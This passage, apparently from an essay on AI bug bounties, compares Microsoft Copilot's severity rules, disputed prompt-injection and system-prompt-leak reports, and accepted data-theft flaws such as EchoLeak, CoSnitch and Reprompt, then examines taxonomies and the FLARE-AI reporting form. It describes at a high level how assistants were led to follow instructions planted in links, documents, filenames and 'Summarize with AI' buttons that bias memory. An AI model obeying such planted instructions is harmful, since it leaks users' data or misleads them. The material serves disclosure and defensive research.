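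The upload filter is harder to judge because the answer depends on its purpose. If the filter protects Microsoft's software from dangerous files, getting past it defeats a security control. If it only steers users toward formats that Copilot handles well, getting past it gains very little. Mynavi News reported that one other researcher agreed with Russell that this was a vulnerability, while others saw it as an ordinary failure to check input. The table has no entry for upload filters, so it does not resolve this disagreement.

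Microsoft did accept reports in which an outsider could reach a victim's data. One covered CoSnitch, a set of three linked flaws that the security company Varonis reported in December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, if the victim clicked a link, an attacker could take whatever the victim had shared with Copilot, as well as data from any connected email account, file storage or calendar. Microsoft assigned a CVE identifier with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and fixed the flaws in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

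CoSnitch also shows a weakness in Microsoft's rule. Varonis's researchers learned partly from Copilot's own answers how its safeguards worked. Such information would probably not have qualified on its own, for much the same reason as a leaked system prompt, but it helped them find a serious flaw. This doesn't mean Microsoft should pay for every leaked prompt. A researcher who finds one may still do better to investigate what an attacker could do with it than to report it immediately.

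### Whether disputes come from different definitions

According to Mynavi News, BleepingComputer concluded that the Copilot dispute arose from differences in definition and perspective. Researchers consider a problem a vulnerability if it creates a risk, while Microsoft requires a clear breach of a security boundary. This supports the first premise. But a person can understand a company's definition and still think it is wrong.

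Russell mainly argued that the fault lay in Microsoft's implementation rather than in language models generally, because Anthropic's Claude refused all the same methods when he tested them on it. This comparison is some evidence that Microsoft could have prevented the behavior, but it doesn't show that the behavior breached anyone's security. Anthropic doesn't try to keep Claude's system prompt secret, so it would also have turned down a report that Claude had revealed it.

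A clear table can prevent disputes caused by a researcher misunderstanding the rule. It can't settle a disagreement about what the rule should be, but researchers can use it to discover that disagreement before they spend a week on the work.

Some disputes are about how a company handles a report. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a researcher describes telling Microsoft about a Copilot problem that could make an organization's audit log, its record of who did what, inaccurate. Microsoft had published a guide to what reporters should expect, but he wrote that "nothing went according to plan". He later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier and that Microsoft had not fixed it. This is only the researcher's side, but better categories would not have helped with either complaint.

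Researchers may also exaggerate. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the writer admits that he is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because he has seen too many overhyped ones. Security companies sell products and get publicity from naming a vulnerability, so some would probably describe a minor problem as serious even if they knew the vendor's rules well. The writer still found Zenity's report sobering. Zenity had built a copy of a customer service agent and shown that a stranger could email it and get customer data back. An interest in publicity is a reason to check a report carefully, but the report may still be right.

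### Whether researchers choose their targets by the rules

It is unclear whether Russell had read Microsoft's table before he started. If he had, the second and third premises both failed, because he knew the definition and reported the problems anyway. If he hadn't, only the third failed.

Finding the relevant rule takes some effort because Microsoft publishes its severity table separately from its bounty pages, and the Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot bounties each have a page with its own exclusions. On the Copilot bounty page in December 2025, Microsoft excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker and warned that some related services might fall under the Microsoft 365 program. As of May 2026, the Microsoft 365 Copilot page had a nearly identical exclusion, but a report rejected there could still qualify under another document, the Standard Award Policy. This helps researchers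 who choose the wrong program, but it also means they can't learn from one page whether Microsoft will pay.

Varonis reported at least three flaws that Microsoft fixed, all of which let an outsider take a victim's data through Copilot. These reports would be consistent with Varonis using Microsoft's ratings to pick its targets, but experienced researchers would look for data theft anyway, because it is the most serious risk in a product that reads people's email.

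Aim Security, another security company, told Fortune (2025) that its researchers spent about three months taking Microsoft 365 Copilot apart to look for an equivalent of the "zero-click" attacks known from mobile phones, which need no action by the victim. They found one, later called EchoLeak. Microsoft's table also uses the term "zero-click" and gives this kind of attack its highest rating for prompt injection. But Aim's idea came from ordinary security research, so researchers can share Microsoft's definition without reading its table.

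A taxonomy probably helps inexperienced researchers most. Someone who has never reported a vulnerability doesn't know that companies usually ignore attacks that affect only the attacker's own account, and may spend weeks on such an attack. These researchers may also be the least likely to find the taxonomy. A company could reach them by showing the relevant rules on the reporting form when they pick a category, before they write the report.

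### Whether triagers apply the rules consistently

The table below compares Russell's reports with five that Microsoft accepted. Its descriptions of EchoLeak and of Reprompt, the earliest of Varonis's three flaws, draw partly on Hacking Passion's account.

| Report | What an attacker could do | What the victim had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Take data from the victim's files | Nothing | CVE identifier, severity 9.3 |
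| Reprompt | Take personal data and continue after the chat was closed | Click once | Fixed |
| SearchLeak | Take sensitive data from the victim's email | Click once | Rated critical, fixed |
| CoSnitch | Take data from Copilot and connected accounts | Click once | CVE identifier, severity 8.8, fixed |
| ChatMate | Question the victim's Copilot | Ask Copilot about a malicious document | CVE identifier, severity 8.8, fixed |
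| Russell's reports | Nothing to another user, as far as the accounts show | There was no victim | Closed |

Microsoft accepted all five reports in which an outsider could access a victim's data and closed the ones in which nobody else was affected, so it was consistent on the question that mattered most to Russell. However, these are cases that became public, mostly because security companies wrote about them. They don't include researchers whose reports were borderline or who accepted a rejection quietly.

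The severity ratings fit the table less well. SearchLeak, which Varonis made public in June 2026, required the victim to click a link, and Microsoft's table rates such attacks Important. Yet Microsoft rated it critical, according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews. Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, either of which could explain the difference. It may instead have rated SearchLeak under an ordinary category such as information disclosure. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right. The researchers had no reason to complain about a rating higher than the table implied, but they would probably have disputed one lower than it implied.

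Microsoft's handling of a report from Tenable, another security company, fits the published categories even less well. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how a file's name could sometimes make GitHub's coding assistant follow instructions. In October 2025, Microsoft told Tenable that this was intended design, not a vulnerability. The table rates an injection by its effect and has no exception for behavior that follows from the design. Microsoft may have meant that the assistant is supposed to read file names, which is reasonable, but nobody designed it to follow instructions in them. The table could have settled the dispute if the two sides had argued about what an attacker could achieve with such a file name.

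Severity ratings are also a poor guide to when a company will fix a problem. Microsoft received the Reprompt report on August 31, 2025 and patched the flaw on January 13, 2026, according to HotHardware's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. The fix took about four and a half months, compared with two for ChatMate and about eight for CoSnitch. Bug hunters complain more about slow replies than about unclear scope, so a company could publish excellent categories and still leave many of them unhappy.

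### Objections to published categories

AI products change quickly, so categories go out of date. Microsoft treated system prompt extraction as a vulnerability in 2023 but had excluded it by the end of 2024, so a researcher working from an old copy would have been wrong about the rule. The November 2024 version shows no publication date, which makes this mistake easier. Revising a bad rule is still better than keeping it, and a company can prevent most of the confusion by dating each version, listing what changed, and judging a report by the rules in force when the researcher submitted it.

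Companies also keep the right to ignore their own categories. Microsoft may classify problems that its table doesn't cover as it sees fit, change the classifications at any time, and reject bounty submissions at its sole discretion. This discretion can also work in a researcher's favor. In a profile of one of its researchers, Microsoft (2026) says that reports first met with skepticism often succeed after clear reasoning and respectful discussion. This is plausible, although Microsoft is unlikely to profile researchers who argued without success.

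It is useful for a company to be able to accept problems that aren't on its list, because nobody can foresee every flaw. But if it can also refuse listed problems, the list loses most of its value to researchers. The company could limit such refusals, for example by promising to explain each one in writing, while still accepting unlisted problems. It could then publish a summary of the refusal without the technical details, so that other researchers learn how it interprets the rule.

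The published taxonomies also don't match. OWASP's list of risks for language models is the best known, but its numbering has changed between editions. The table uses the cross-references in the taxonomy of Mozilla's 0DIN program.

| OWASP number | Meaning in 2023–24 | Meaning in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption (exhausting a system's resources) |

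A report that mentions only "LLM10" could concern a stolen model or an overloaded server. Taxonomies also divide problems differently. 0DIN has one entry for prompt injection, which it links to three techniques in MITRE ATLAS and three risks in OWASP's 2025 list. 0DIN rates that entry's severity from low to high because the consequences vary so much.

Published categories are inconsistent about system prompt leakage. OWASP's 2025 list gives it its own entry, so a researcher who reads only the headings would think it is a vulnerability. But according to TecnetOne, OWASP's guidance is that exposing the prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself, and that the risk comes from what the prompt contains or from using it to enforce security rules. 0DIN rates prompt extraction as low severity, HackerOne's sample criteria rate it as high, and Microsoft excludes it. A researcher arguing with a triager could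 therefore cite a respected source for almost any position.

To resolve these disputes, companies need common names for problems, so that a report means the same thing wherever the researcher sends it. They don't need identical rules, because how serious a problem is depends on the product, and each company can decide that for itself. Ordinary software security already works roughly this way. The Common Weakness Enumeration provides names for types of mistakes, and each company's own policy determines whether it will pay for a report.

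The most serious objection is that a clear exclusion can end a dispute without helping anyone who is harmed. Microsoft's security researchers found over 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button could make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source and favor it in later answers. The user might then get biased advice about health or money without knowing why. No data leaves the user's account, so this would be a content-related issue with no rating in Microsoft's severity table. Under Google's 2025 rules, it would probably count as context manipulation, which pays up to $5,000.

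Microsoft has added defenses against these prompts even without giving them a rating. Its portal also accepts content-related reports, though it doesn't pay for them. The objection is stronger for companies that exclude a problem without saying where else to report it. They could avoid this by listing a contact next to each exclusion, even if it is only an email address that someone reads. Some excluded problems, such as leaked prompts with nothing sensitive in them, do so little harm that they may not need one.

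### Accepting every flaw and sorting it afterward

Longpre and colleagues took a different approach with FLARE-AI, a reporting form that they designed to connect the existing channels, not to replace them. They don't ask the researcher to decide whether a problem is in scope. The form accepts every flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
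2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions classify the flaw and determine which questions come next. For example, questions about attackers appear only if malicious use is plausible. If the answer to the third question is yes, the normal process stops and the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The table gives likely answers for the five sample reports.

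| Report | Already caused harm? | Usable with bad intent? |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful instructions | Not as far as the reporter knows | Yes |
| B: mail sent to a stranger | Only if it has happened outside a test | Yes |
| C: revealed system prompt | Probably not | Depends on what the prompt contains |
| D: falsehood about a person | Yes, if the person has suffered from it | Only if someone can cause it deliberately |
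| E: deleted files | Yes | Only if an outsider can trigger it |

Report E fit none of the company categories but is easy to classify here. Report C remains uncertain, though the reporter can send it anyway.

Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. The form links to the product maker's policies and suggests where to send the report. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. Longpre and colleagues designed the system not to store reports and to put each one in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, which should make it easier to route.

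FLARE-AI also needs categories, and takes its list of flaws from OWASP and its list of harms from AIAAIC, an organization that records AI incidents. But a wrong category is much less serious for the researcher than in a company program, where it can lead to a rejection. A FLARE-AI report still reaches its recipients, who can correct the label.

If Russell had used FLARE-AI, the form would have accepted all four problems and could have sent them to Microsoft and several other organizations. Microsoft would presumably have made the same decision. He would have had a record that others could compare with similar reports, and he might have found a recipient who cared more about system prompts, but neither would have earned him a bounty. FLARE-AI reduces disputes about where a problem belongs, but not disputes about whether a company should fix it or pay for it.

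A broad form also moves work from reporters to recipients. Each organization still has to sort what it receives, and one weak report could now take up time at several of them. Longpre and colleagues hope the structured questions will make triage faster, but they warn that larger organizations may benefit more, because small developers may lack the staff to connect their systems to the new format.

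So far, the evidence concerns the form's design. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, which Longpre and colleagues fixed. Several organizations have also committed to receiving reports through the system. This shows that people can use the form and that some recipients want it. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research whether it increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination.

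Even well-designed sorting questions can be misapplied. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news about AI harms, labeled CoSnitch an incident rather than a hazard, although Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The monitor's AI-generated explanation, in *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, is that the demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". By Longpre and colleagues' definitions, a direct pathway to harm is a hazard or vulnerability, not an incident. If databases separate incidents from hazards differently, anyone who combines their records will miscount how often AI systems hurt people.

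### Measuring the effect of a rule change

The best test of whether published categories reduce disputes would compare a company's records from before and after it published them. Google's figures come close to allowing this comparison. About one in six AI reports led to a product change in the first year after Google published its 2023 table, but this figure covers only the period after the table. Google's payments also rose after it reorganized its rules in October 2025, but it also raised rewards at that time.

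The choice of measure would affect the answer. Suppose a company that publishes a taxonomy records these invented results for the year before and the year after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reports accepted | 300 | 280 |
| Reports rejected | 700 | 220 |
| Rejections disputed | 70 | 44 |

The company could truthfully announce that disputes had fallen by 37% and that it was accepting 56% of reports, up from 30%. But it would also have received 20 fewer valid reports, and the share of rejections that researchers disputed would have risen from 10% to 20%. This could easily happen if clear rules mainly discouraged hopeless reports and left the borderline ones, which people have more reason to argue about. The taxonomy would have saved triagers a lot of time, but the company would need to find out whether the 20 missing reports were important.

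A company could test more directly whether its categories give researchers and triagers the same definition of what is in scope. It could remove the decisions from 100 old reports and ask researchers and triagers to judge independently which are in scope. The first participants would work without the published categories, and then different people would judge the same reports using them. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that Piao and colleagues used, is (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *o* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance. If researchers and triagers each accept half the reports, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. A rise in observed agreement from 70% to 85% would then raise kappa from 0.4 to 0.7.

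This test wouldn't depend on how many reports arrive or how much the company pays. It would also be easy enough to run before the company publishes a new version of its rules. The reports on which the groups still disagreed would show which categories need better examples.
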